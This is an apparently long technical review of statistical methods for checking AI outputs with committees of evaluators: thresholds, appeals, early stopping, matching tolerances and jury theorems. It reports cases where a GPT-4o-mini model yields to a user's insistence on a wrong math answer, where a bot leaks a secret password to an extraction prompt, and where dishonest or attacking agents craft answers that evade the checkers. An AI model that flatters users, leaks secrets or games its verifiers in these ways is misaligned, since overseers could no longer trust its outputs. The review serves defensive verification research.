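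The method was tested on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model then gave an incorrect answer 62 times in 100. In the second, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret, but a user's prompt extracted it 11 times in 50. Both tests used six checkers and ran until 1,000 outputs had passed.

| | Mathematics problem | Password |
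|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Predicted, simple estimate | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted, detailed estimate | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Observed | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Outputs generated | 2,405 | 1,137 |

The predictions are good, but the description of the rule is not quite right. The 2026 paper gives the rule as four approvals out of six, but its simple predictions can be reproduced only if three are enough. The difference arises because, in the first version (Watts and Sokol, 2024), four was the number of disapprovals that triggered a new output. Requiring four approvals would have lowered the simple predictions to about 3.7% and 0.35%. On the password task, the stricter rule would have raised the cost by only about 2%, because good outputs nearly always pass.

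Watts and Sokol also prove that if the output with the highest approval rate is safe, the failure rate can be made as small as desired, falling exponentially as the cost rises. As n grows, the company can set k/n just below that approval rate, which makes every other output vanishingly unlikely to pass.

Suppose the condition fails because checkers approve good answers 90% of the time, but one answer in 100 contains a subtle fault that they approve 95% of the time. Whatever n and k are, the faulty answer is at least as likely to pass as a good one, so at least 1% of released answers will be faulty. Strict thresholds raise that share. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible outputs is enormous. For the same reason, their projection of one failure in a trillion, at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked output, is not a believable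 forecast. It rests on samples of at most 100 outputs, which would probably miss a bad output that appears once in 1,000.

The procedure also repeats until an answer passes. If the generator can't produce a good answer to some question, the system will eventually release a bad one that passes by chance. A limit on the number of attempts would prevent this but leave some questions unanswered.

### Referring close cases to a larger committee

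Human-written work is too expensive to regenerate, so a company will usually refer close cases to more evaluators. Reserving the extra evaluators for close cases can save many votes, because clear cases need only a few.

But the first committee's band has to be wide. The billing company refers a change to a larger committee when 7 or 8 of 15 evaluators approve. At a pool share of 0.60, the 15 evaluators firmly reject the change 9.5% of the time, and those cases never reach the larger committee. If the company refers changes with 4 to 11 approvals, the chance of a wrong firm rejection drops to 0.2%.

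Suppose 90 of every 100 changes are clear, with a pool share of 0.90, and the other ten are close, with a pool share of 0.60. Suppose also that referred cases go to a majority vote of 231 new evaluators. With the wide band, a clear change takes about 28 votes on average and a close one about 225. The average over all changes is about 48 votes, compared with 231 if every change went straight to the large committee.

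Most designs published by organisations let the parties decide whether to refer a case to a larger panel. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a court for disputes on the Solana blockchain, such as whether a freelancer delivered the agreed work. Three randomly drawn jurors vote first, and people who have staked more money are more likely to be drawn. Anyone can then appeal to a new panel of 7, then 15, then 31. If a vote is tied, the court draws another panel of the same size. The appellant pays the new jurors' fees, a refundable bond of the same amount, and a small contribution to a bounty for successful appeals. If each juror's fee is $5, an appeal to the panel of 31 requires $315.

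Under this system, whether a verdict is appealed depends on what the loser is willing to pay, so a unanimous verdict can go to appeal and a 2–1 verdict can stand. Schuh points out that nothing forces a losing party to appeal, and that an attacker could pay the victim not to. The series of appeal panels is also too short for close cases. If the votes are independent draws and 70% of the pool (weighted by stake) favours one side, a panel of three contradicts the pool's majority about 22% of the time and a panel of 31 just under 1% of the time. If only 55% favours one side, the panel of 31 contradicts the majority about 29% of the time. Schuh adds that larger panels make a correct verdict more likely only under Condorcet's assumptions about jurors.

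*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has other computers repeat a calculation to check whether a computer in a shared network ran the AI model it was supposed to run. If the committee finds against the computer's operator, the operator can demand one new check by a larger committee. If the members neither approve the result nor agree on a different one, the outcome is indeterminate.

Wang and colleagues choose the size of the second committee with the same 1/m² formula, where the margin m is how far the share of honest and accurate checkers exceeds one half. If that share is 60%, the second committee needs 231 members for a 1% error. In their example, an operator receives 6 if accepted, loses 2 if rejected, and loses 10 after a failed appeal. A rejected operator therefore gains by appealing only if its chance of winning is above one half, as it is for an honest operator but not for a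 cheat.

A company can also refer close cases to a better judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) proposes a cascade in which an AI judge decides only when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case to another judge. The method provides a statistical guarantee of agreement with human judgements. Referring a case can help where a larger committee cannot, but the result no longer estimates the pool verdict, and this also applies when the billing company asks a senior engineer.

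### Why repeated looks raise the error

Referring a case to another committee adds another opportunity for a wrong verdict by chance. Suppose 40% of a pool of evaluators would approve a change. A majority vote of 15 evaluators wrongly accepts it 21% of the time, and a majority vote of 31 does so 13% of the time. If the agent that wrote the change can appeal a rejection by the 15 to a fresh committee of 31, but nobody can appeal an acceptance, the chance of a wrong acceptance rises to 31%, which is higher than with either committee alone.

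The same thing happens when someone keeps testing a single committee as it grows and stops when the result suits them. Suppose a test wrongly finds a majority in an evenly split pool 5% of the time when applied once. If it is applied at five equally spaced points as the votes arrive, the chance of finding a false majority at least once rises to about 14%, and at ten points to about 19%. If the company keeps adding votes and testing indefinitely, it is certain to find one.

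Early results can also be reversed. Suppose a company polls a fixed list in random order, updating its decision as votes come in. Lago and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the chance that this running decision will at some later point differ from the full list's decision. For a list of 600 with 55% in favour, the chance is about 41% after 60 votes, 16% after 150, and 1.4% after 300.

Stopping early is harmless when the remaining votes can't change the verdict. Watts and Sokol note that a company with a fixed n and k can save votes by stopping once k approvals have arrived or become impossible.

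For other kinds of early stopping, the company has to correct the test. If it plans ten looks in advance, it can divide δ by ten. At a tolerance of 0.10 and δ = 0.01, this raises the committee size at the first look from 231 to 346.

Another method is to stop when one side is ahead by a fixed number of votes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to check each move as AI models solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves. If the leading side has a share p of the pool and the required lead is k votes, the chance that the wrong side gets there first is

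1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

At a pool share of 0.60, stopping once one answer leads by 12 votes keeps the error below 1%, even with the count checked after every vote. It takes about 59 votes on average, less than half of what a committee of fixed size needs. But the company has to assume a minimum margin when it chooses the lead. At a pool share of 0.52, the same rule gives the wrong answer about 28% of the time.

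A third method works for any margin. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each vote, at even odds, that it will be an approval. If no more than half the pool approves, the bets are fair at best, and an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching $100 to 1%. The company can therefore accept as soon as the gambler reaches $100, and use a second gambler, who bets on rejections, to decide when to reject. If each gambler stakes a fifth of their money on every vote, a pool share of 0.60 leads to acceptance after roughly 230 votes on average. That is about four times as many as waiting for a lead of 12 takes, because this method doesn't assume a margin. If the pool is evenly split, the method will usually never give a verdict.

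*Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) credits Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) with a certificate of this kind for AI answers, which requires the leading answer to have an overall majority. *CITE* (2026) requires only that the leading answer be more common than each of its rivals, which is useful when the remaining votes are scattered over many answers. Both assume independent votes. *Realized versus Population Reliability* warns that when AI runs share the first part of their reasoning, a certificate that looks valid may certify the wrong thing.

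## Tolerance between answers: when two evaluators count as agreeing

Evaluators often work out their own answer, such as a number, a score or a written explanation, instead of approving or rejecting the submitted one. The two answers count as agreeing if they differ by no more than the *matching tolerance*, τ.

Suppose the billing company's AI agent gives each code change a risk score from 0 to 10, and 15 evaluators check the score by rating the change themselves. With a matching tolerance of 1 point, an evaluator who gives a 6 approves a submitted score of 7, and an evaluator who gives a 5 rejects it. The company then counts approvals as before. The matching tolerance is measured in risk points and determines how each evaluator votes, while the tolerance band of 0.45 to 0.55 is a range of vote shares and applies only after they have voted. A badly chosen matching tolerance changes the pool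 share, so a larger committee will only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

### Rejecting honest scores or passing biased ones

Suppose honest scores vary around a change's true risk, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.8 points. The difference between two honest scores then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13 points. Suppose also that a faulty agent's scores vary just as much but average 3 points too low.

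| Matching tolerance | Two honest scores match | A biased score matches an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 34% | 1% |
| 1 point | 62% | 4% |
| 2 points | 92% | 19% |
| 3 points | 99% | 50% |

A tolerance of 1 point rejects nearly all the biased scores but also more than a third of honest comparisons. At 2 points, most honest scores match, but so does about one in five biased scores.

These figures describe a single comparison. A committee compares many scores with the same submitted score, so its votes are not independent. If an honest agent's score is 1.2 points too high, only about 40% of honest evaluators will match it at a tolerance of 1 point, and a larger committee will reject it more reliably. In a very large committee, the evaluators' own errors no longer matter, but the error in the submitted score remains. A majority vote then rejects 22% of honest scores and accepts 0.6%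 of biased ones at a tolerance of 1 point. At 2 points, it rejects about 1% of honest scores and accepts 11% of biased ones.

Less noisy submissions would improve both figures. If the agent submits the average of four independent scores, a very large committee with a tolerance of 1 point rejects only about 1% of honest submissions and almost never accepts a biased one. The company could also skip matching and average the committee's scores, using a method that limits the influence of extreme ones.

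### Matching rules in use

GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* gives rules for a network in which one computer, the leader, proposes a result and others, the validators, vote on it. When the result is a price from a website, each validator fetches the price again and accepts a difference of up to 2%, because the price may have changed in the meantime. For quality scores from 0 to 10, the tolerance is 1 point, except that a 0 matches only another 0 because it means rejection.

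The rule also has to specify whether a difference exactly equal to the tolerance counts as a match. In GenLayer's *Equivalence Principle Mechanism*, ratings of 4.5 and 4.6 match under a tolerance of 0.1. This matters for whole-number scores because a tolerance of 1 point would require identical scores if a difference of exactly 1 point did not count as a match.

Some answers differ only in notation or formatting. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) compares four rules for marking mathematics answers. The strictest requires identical text, another ignores spacing and typesetting commands, and a third accepts numbers that match to within one part in 10,000. The most flexible also treats 50% and 0.5 as equal and ignores the order of items in a list. The plain numerical rule could not handle percentages, intervals or sets, so without the flexible rule those answers would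 have silently dropped out of the paper's count of disagreements.

Even a repeated calculation can need a tolerance, because different chips may round numbers differently. In *TAO* (2025), committee members settle disputes about a neural network's output by rerunning the disputed operation. Each member compares the pattern of errors across the whole result with limits calibrated for that operation, and the majority decides.

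A report that evaluators agreed is of little use unless it states the tolerance. *DISCERN* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific tasks, graded their work with a fixed program and then with an AI model, and people settled the disagreements. On one part of the test, the comparison flagged no discrepancies, although five of the simulated worlds contained differences too small to be flagged.

### Fitting the tolerance to each output

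A single tolerance for all outputs has to be wide enough for those on which honest evaluators differ most, so it is too wide for the rest. This was a large problem in an experiment in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026). The AI model Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions from HotpotQA, a public set of factual questions. To check a submitted answer, a challenger ran the model on the same question up to five more times and measured the distance between the *embedding* of the submitted answer and that of each new one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 1 for unrelated texts.

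The challenger accepted the submitted answer if the median distance was within the tolerance. With an odd number of runs, this rule is equivalent to a majority vote in which each run approves any answer within the tolerance, so the results are also relevant to committees.

Alimoğlu chose the fixed tolerance, 0.608, because it best separated repeated answers to one question from answers to different questions. On new questions it accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs and rejected 104 of 105 mismatched ones. It did much worse on confident but false answers to the right question, where the challenger caught 3 of 29 with one run and 2 of 29 with five.

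One false answer reversed the order of two Civil War battles, but its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115 because both texts were about the same battles. The typical false answer was 0.240 from the new runs, far inside the tolerance. More than half of any honest pool would match an answer like that, so adding evaluators makes its acceptance more certain. This failure differs from the 29 February fault, which most evaluators in the pool could not detect. Here the new run had the battles in the right order, but the matching rule still counted the two answers as agreeing.

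Alimoğlu then tried a tolerance calculated separately for each question:

τ = mean distance between the new runs + one standard deviation of those distances

The tolerance for a question widens as the model's repeated answers to it vary more. The table compares this rule with two fixed tolerances on the same data.

| Rule | Honest answers accepted, of 15 | False answers caught, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
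| Fixed at 0.608, five runs | 15 | 2 |
| Fixed at 0.437, five runs | 15 | 9 |
| Calculated per question, five runs | 15 | 19 |
| Calculated per question, four runs | 13 | 20 |
| Calculated per question, three runs | 12 | 19 |

The tolerance of 0.437 is the best fixed value that rejects no honest answer. Alimoğlu could find it only by looking at the results, so the comparison favors the fixed value. Even so, it detected fewer than half as many false answers as the calculated tolerance did.

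Extra runs reduced the calculated rule's rejections of honest answers from 3 of 15 to none, but did not help it catch more false answers. Five runs give ten distances from which to estimate the normal spread, compared with only three distances from three runs. With so few answers, accepting all 15 is still compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 20%. The gap between 2 and 19 false answers caught is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it comes from one model, one set of questions and one distance measure. Both rules accepted the reversed battles.

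The calculated tolerance is also harder for an attacker to predict, because it depends on runs made after the submission. Alimoğlu built an attacker that knew the rule, estimated the tolerance from its own runs and submitted the most promising of four false answers. The challenger caught 11 of the attacker's 15 attempts with the calculated tolerance and none with the fixed tolerance of 0.608.

Some of the spread between honest answers is avoidable. In an early test, two honest answers to one question were 0.95 apart because the software had picked up settings from the computer it ran on. A company should look for causes like this before it widens a tolerance.

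### Auditing a claimed average when evaluators disagree

Matching also lets an auditor check someone else's scores without repeating all of the work. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider a company that claims its model's outputs have a certain average score, such as 0.70 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The company and the auditor use different evaluators. On all but a share r of the outputs, their two scores lie within τ of each other. On the remaining outputs, they may differ by any amount. The two averages can therefore differ by at most

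κ = r + (1 − r)τ

The auditor must accept claims that are nearly right and reject claims that are badly wrong. Let g be the gap between the largest error that must pass and the error above which a claim must fail. Disagreement between the evaluators can make a good claim look worse by κ and a bad claim look better by κ, so the usable gap is η = g − 2κ. The method requires η to be positive, so if r = 0.05 and τ = 0.10, then κ = 0.145 and g must be more than 0.29.

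Nearly all of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose the auditor's evaluator gives 5% of outputs a 0, another 5% a 1 and the rest 0.1. The company's evaluator might give these three groups 1, 1 and 0.2, for an average of 0.28, or it might give every output a 0. Both possibilities are within the limits on disagreement, and the auditor's scores are the same in both. Couteau and colleagues use this construction to prove that no method works if g is less than 2r + 2(1 − 2r)τ, which is 0.28 in the example. This holds regardless of how much checking the auditor does or how much computing power is available.

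"Banded" in their *banded test* refers to the matching tolerance τ, not the tolerance band on votes. When the gap is large enough, the test works as follows.

1. The auditor draws a random list of outputs. The company scores all of them and states the total.
2. The auditor rejects the claim at once if this total implies an average too far from the claimed one.
3. Otherwise the auditor secretly picks one output from the list. The company splits the list into two halves and states a subtotal for each, and the subtotals must add up to the total. The auditor reveals which half contains the chosen output, and the company splits that half in the same way. They continue until only the chosen output is left, with a score that the company has stated.
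4. The auditor scores the output and records a miss if the two scores differ by more than τ.
5. The auditor repeats steps 3 and 4 many times with new picks, and accepts the claim if the share of misses is at most r + η/2.

An honest company's share of misses is rarely much above r. A company that overstates its total must place the excess somewhere in the list, because the subtotals have to add up, and it commits to both halves before it learns which one the auditor will follow. It can hide an excess of up to τ on each output without causing a miss. The remaining excess raises the expected share of misses to at least r + 3η/4, which is above the limit for acceptance.

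For a failure probability of δ, the banded test requires 64(r + η) ln(12/δ)/η² evaluations by the auditor and 32 ln(12/δ)/η² by the company. An alternative test records a miss with a probability equal to the difference between the two scores, so it also penalizes an honest company for small differences. If r = 0, τ = 0.10, η = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the auditor needs about 45,000 evaluations for the banded test and 357,000 for the alternative. The company needs about 2.3 million.

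By Hoeffding's inequality, an auditor who scored a random sample without the company's help would need about 106,000 evaluations, so the banded test cuts the auditor's work by more than half in this example. With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.01, the test no longer reduces the work once r + η exceeds about 0.023, so it is worthwhile only for fine distinctions between evaluators who rarely disagree badly. A tighter proof might extend that range.

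Couteau and colleagues also prove lower limits on the number of evaluations the auditor needs. For claimed averages between 0.50 and 0.75 and small permitted errors, any method needs at least r/(513(g − 2r)²) evaluations. A separate lower limit is proportional to 1/g. For yes/no scores, where τ = 0, the number of evaluations the banded test uses matches these limits up to a constant factor. A test that uses fewer evaluations may exist for finer scores.

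The test takes r and τ as given, so the company and the auditor would have to estimate them, for example by scoring a shared sample. The limits also allow for the worst case, where all disagreements push the average in the same direction. The honest risk scores from the earlier example, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, differ by more than 0.2 about 8% of the time. That gives κ ≈ 0.26, so the test would need a gap of more than half the scale, even though errors like these would mostly cancel in an average.

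### When the answers are texts

Subtracting two scores shows how far apart they are, but deciding whether two explanations agree takes a further judgement, which can be wrong. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025), a post about GenLayer's network, describes the aim as agreement on meaning instead of identical output.

The simplest approach is to compare only the part of the text that matters. For a question about a football match, GenLayer recommends that validators compare the winner and the score and ignore the written analysis. If an answer cannot be reduced in this way, an AI model can judge whether the two texts are equivalent, given a statement of what has to match. The people who run GenLayer's validators can adapt the prompt for this comparison, so two validators may apply different tolerances to the same pair of texts without this being visible in their votes.

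*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) tested several automatic ways to compare explanations. Groups of ten AI agents judged claims about the climate and gave reasons. In each group, two dishonest agents reached the same verdict as most of the honest ones but corrupted the reasoning, for instance by drawing a broader conclusion than the evidence supported. A tolerance on embeddings, set at 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees), was meant to exclude the corrupted explanations. But a tenth of the honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians from the centre of the honest group, while the typical corrupted explanation was 0.58 to 0.85 radians away, depending on the type of attack. A tolerance wide enough to accept nine in ten honest explanations would therefore accept most of the corrupted ones too.

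The table shows how well five tests separated corrupted explanations from honest ones. The middle column gives the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen corrupted explanation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover different types of attack.

| Test | Ranks the corrupted text as more suspicious | Corrupted texts caught when 5% of honest ones are flagged |
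|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0 to 8% |
| Overlap with words most other agents used | 0.87 to 0.98 | 38 to 80% |
| Overlap in the evidence cited | 0.55 to 0.61 | 0% |
| AI judge (GPT-4o) rating the support for each text | 0.78 to 0.88 | 10 to 50% |
| Model trained to detect contradictions | 0.65 | 5 to 25% |

Counting shared words worked best, even though it involves no understanding of the text. Embeddings are designed to ignore changes of wording, and these attacks often changed only a few words, such as a quantity or a time span. The results for the AI judge and the contradiction detector come from only ten claims, compared with 50 for the other tests. Xu and colleagues conclude that no filter can work when honest explanations vary this much, but their figures for shared words do not support such a strong conclusion. Those figures may still overstate how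 well the method works, because the researchers did not test an attacker who copies the common vocabulary and reverses its meaning.

Restricting the form of the answer had a larger effect on the spread of honest answers. When agents answered a specific question in at most six words instead of writing a paragraph, the median distance of honest answers from their centre fell from 0.430 to 0.020 radians, while corrupted answers stayed at about 0.68. This test covered only eight claims and used cruder attacks. Honest answers this short are often nearly identical, so comparing the text directly may be enough.

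Matches between pairs do not guarantee that a whole group agrees. With a tolerance of 1 point, scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 form a chain of matches, although 5 and 8 are 3 points apart. Xu and colleagues found that their software grouped explanations through such chains. In 5 of 73 groups, no explanation was within the tolerance of all the others. They recommend requiring every group to have an explanation that is, and adding this requirement barely changed their results.

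Comparing answers with each other is a poor test when several different answers are correct. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) deals with questions about cause and effect, where there may be more than one valid set of variables to control for. Its program checks each proposed set against the rules of causal inference, so two different sets can both pass. Two good summaries of an article may also have little in common. GenLayer's validators can judge a summary against the article and a list of criteria without writing their own summaries.

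*Rubricon* (2026) breaks the judgement of a text into separate yes/no criteria. An AI model sees the text with one criterion at a time and judges each criterion three times. In a committee that works this way, each evaluator must still combine these judgements into one verdict before the count, for the reason shown in the refund example. The criteria must also concern the substance of the answer. GenLayer warns that a validator verifies only the format if it just checks that a summary is present and a confidence figure is in range.

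## What a growing committee makes certain, and what it does not

A company that has chosen a threshold and a matching rule may hope to make its verdicts correct by asking more evaluators. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which this works. It assumes that there are two possible verdicts, one of them correct, and that the majority decides. It also assumes that every evaluator judges correctly with the same probability q, which is greater than one half, and that their judgements are statistically independent. Then a committee with an odd number of members becomes more likely to reach the correct verdict as it grows, and the probability approaches 1.

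The approach to 1 follows from the law of large numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. The share of correct votes in a committee of n has mean q and variance q(1 − q)/n. The majority is wrong only if this share falls short of q by more than q − ½. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of such a miss to the variance divided by the square of the distance:

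P(wrong majority) ≤ q(1 − q) / (n(q − ½)²)

The right side shrinks to zero as n grows.

To see why accuracy also rises at every step, add two evaluators to an odd committee of n. They can change the verdict only if one side leads by a single vote and both of them vote for the other side. Subtracting the chance that they spoil a correct verdict from the chance that they repair a wrong one gives the change in accuracy:

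C(n, (n+1)/2) × (q(1 − q))^((n+1)/2) × (2q − 1)

This is positive whenever q is above one half. At q = 0.70, a committee of 15 is right 95% of the time. At q = 0.51, accuracy rises slowly with committee size because of the 1/m² law for close cases. A committee of 15 is right 53% of the time, one of 1,001 about 74%, and one of 10,001 about 98%.

If q is below one half, the factor 2q − 1 is negative, so every enlargement makes the committee less accurate, and a single evaluator does best. Accuracy approaches zero as the committee grows. At q = 0.30, one evaluator is right 30% of the time and a committee of 15 only 5%.

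Yi Liu (2026) proves in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that if a fair coin settles ties, an even-sized committee is exactly as accurate as the odd-sized committee with one member fewer. Adding a sixteenth evaluator to a committee of fifteen therefore does not improve its accuracy.

The theorem gives the chance of a correct verdict before anyone votes. Afterwards, the lead of the winning side matters more than the committee's size. If one side leads by d votes and q is known, the majority is correct with probability

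1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^d)

For a given q and vote margin, the probability that the majority is right does not depend on the committee size n. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers with q = 0.70, who are together right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6. In theory, the majority in a 501–499 split would also be right 84.5% of the time, but in practice such a close vote would be strong evidence that q is nowhere near 0.70.

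### Why average competence is not enough

The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes aren't necessarily independent just because voters don't influence one another. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, and a misleading witness makes them all more likely to be wrong.

Drawing evaluators at random from a large pool solves this problem for any one output, because q then includes any bias the pool shares. But q is specific to that output, and it can be far below one half even if the same evaluators are right about most other outputs. The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between the theorem's premises, because independence is plausible only if we hold the shared circumstances of a case fixed, while competence above one half is plausible only if we average over many cases.

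For a single output, the theorem adds nothing to the sampling results. As the committee grows, its chance of reaching the pool verdict approaches one, and that verdict is correct if q is above one half. Over a stream of outputs, the committee's accuracy approaches the share of outputs on which most of the pool is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves an equivalent result, that the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances push evaluators' competence below one half.

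Suppose a pool's competence is 0.90 on 80% of outputs and 0.30 on the other 20%. Its average competence is 0.78, but its accuracy peaks at five evaluators. If its competence were 0.78 on every output, accuracy would approach certainty as the committee grew, by Condorcet's theorem.

| Committee size | Right on the easy 80% | Right on the hard 20% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.780 |
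| 3 | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.126 | 0.823 |
| 15 | almost 1 | 0.050 | 0.810 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.800 |

The first few extra evaluators mostly correct occasional mistakes on easy outputs. By the fifth, few of those mistakes remain, but the committee is still becoming less likely to judge hard outputs correctly, which a single evaluator would sometimes do by luck. Going from five to seven evaluators gains 0.005 on the easy outputs and loses 0.007 on the hard ones.

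The decline would disappear if the pool's competence on the hard outputs were lower, at 0.10 instead of 0.30. Accuracy would then start lower, at 0.74, and rise steadily towards 0.80. Whether accuracy declines depends on how the outputs with competence above one half balance those below it. The encyclopedia describes a condition called tendency to competence, which requires competence to exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Liu proves that accuracy never falls with committee size under an equivalent condition. Competences of 0.90 and 0.10 meet it, since both are 0.40 from one half and the higher one is more common. The original example doesn't meet it, because there is no competence of 0.70 to balance the 0.30.

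Liu constructs five populations in which a single randomly sampled evaluator is right 75% of the time, and shows that their accuracy changes in quite different ways as the committee grows. The table adds the accuracy for committees of 5 and 15.

| Competence on different outputs | 1 | 5 | 15 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 75%, 0 on 25% | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1 on 67%, 0.25 on 33% | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.672 | 0.667 |
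| 1 on 58%, 0.60 on 21%, 0.20 on 21% | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| 0.90 on 70%, 0.40 on 30% | 0.750 | 0.789 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| 1 on 49%, 0.51 on 51% | 0.750 | 0.754 | 0.761 | 1 |

In the fourth population, a committee of five is better than one evaluator, but any committee of 23 or more is worse. A company that tried one, three and five evaluators and extrapolated the trend would wrongly conclude that larger committees are always better.

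Developers have seen this with real models. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reported that voting accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of model calls grows, because more calls have opposite effects on easy and difficult questions. Liu notes that this happened with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice physics questions.

A company can measure the effect of committee size by running a trial on outputs whose correct verdicts it knows. If each output receives 15 votes, the company can estimate the accuracy of every committee size up to 15. Liu proves that without further assumptions the trial cannot determine the accuracy of larger committees, however many outputs it includes, because two populations can give identical results for committees of up to 15 and different results for larger ones.

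How quickly accuracy approaches its final value depends on the outputs for which competence is near one half. If competence always differs from one half by at least m, the accuracy of a committee of n evaluators is within exp(−2nm²) of its final value. If competence varies smoothly around one half, the gap may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, in which case halving it takes four times as many evaluators.

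All this assumes two possible verdicts. When evaluators work out their own answers and the most common one wins, the result also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 40% of a pool finds the correct answer. A large committee will almost certainly be wrong if the other 60% all make the same mistake. But if they split evenly between two mistakes, the correct answer leads by 40% to 30% to 30%, and a large committee will almost certainly choose it.

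### When repeated checks let more errors through

AI developers often have a model generate many answers to a question and submit one that an AI judge accepts. They may also run the judge several times on each answer and take a majority vote. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) works out when this makes the submitted answers worse. In the paper's analysis, the system picks at random among the accepted answers. As the number of generated answers grows, its chance of submitting a correct one approaches a ceiling equal to the share of accepted answers that are correct.

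In Iyengar's example, 40 of every 100 answers are correct. The judge always accepts 36 of these and rejects the other four. Of the 60 wrong answers, 36 are convincing and pass any one check 75% of the time, and the other 24 pass 5% of the time. A single check therefore accepts 36 correct answers and, on average, 28.2 wrong ones, so the ceiling is 36/64.2, or 0.561. A majority of very many checks accepts all 36 convincing wrong answers and none of the other 24, so the ceiling falls to 36/72, or 0.500.

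Accepting more wrong answers is not harmful in itself. Suppose instead that every correct answer passes a single check 60% of the time. One check accepts 24 correct answers and 28.2 wrong ones, while a majority of very many checks accepts 40 correct and 36 wrong, so the ceiling rises from 0.460 to 0.526. Iyengar proves that extra checks lower the ceiling exactly when they multiply the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of correct answers accepted.

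Iyengar then tested this on recorded verdicts from eight AI judges, sending each check to a judge chosen at random, so the same judge could serve more than once on a committee of nine. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, going from one check to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter and the average ceiling rose from 0.569 to 0.638. With 64 answers per question, using nine checks instead of one raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

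The losses on MATH-500 were tiny, so the main risk there was running eight useless checks. The example with a fall to 0.500 shows that a loss of that size is possible, but the measurements don't suggest that it is typical.

### How many independent votes a committee is worth

We can also describe shared mistakes by converting a committee's votes into an equivalent number of independent votes. Each correct vote counts as 1 and each wrong vote as 0. Suppose every vote is correct with probability q, and every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 for votes that are always right or wrong together.

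The variance of the number of correct votes has two parts. The n individual votes contribute q(1 − q) each, and the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contribute ρq(1 − q) each. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

q(1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For k independent votes, the variance would be q(1 − q)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of votes:

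n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As committee size n grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.10, the upper limit is 10. A committee of 15 is equivalent to 6.25 independent votes, and a committee of 1,000 is equivalent to 9.9.

When each committee is a random draw from a large pool, the correlation comes from differences between outputs. Two evaluators tend to be right together because some outputs are easy for most of the pool, and wrong together because others are hard. Liu's *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) gives the relation for repeated calls to one model:

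ρ = variance of competence across outputs / (q(1 − q))

Here q is the average competence. The company needs only two votes per output to estimate both quantities, provided that it knows the correct verdicts. In the example with competences of 0.90 and 0.30, the variance is 0.0576 and q(1 − q) is 0.1716, so ρ is about 0.34. Even an unlimited committee is then equivalent to only about three independent votes.

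Calculating a committee's accuracy from its effective number of votes can overstate it. In the example, an unlimited committee is right 80% of the time, but three independent evaluators with q = 0.78 would be right about 88% of the time. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this calculation with a bell-curve approximation, which also gives about 88% for an unlimited committee.

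The effective number of votes measures only how much the share of correct votes varies. Accuracy depends on how often that share exceeds one half, which can differ greatly between two populations with the same variance. The three populations below all have an average competence of 0.78 and a correlation of about 0.34.

| Competence on different outputs | 1 evaluator | 15 evaluators | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
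| 0.90 on 80%, 0.30 on 20% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1 on 54%, 0.518 on 46% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.986 on 58%, just under 0.50 on 42% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

With 15 evaluators the populations are hard to tell apart, but the accuracies their committees approach as they grow differ widely. Liu proves that, for this average and this correlation, the accuracy of an unlimited committee can be anywhere from 0.576 to 1.

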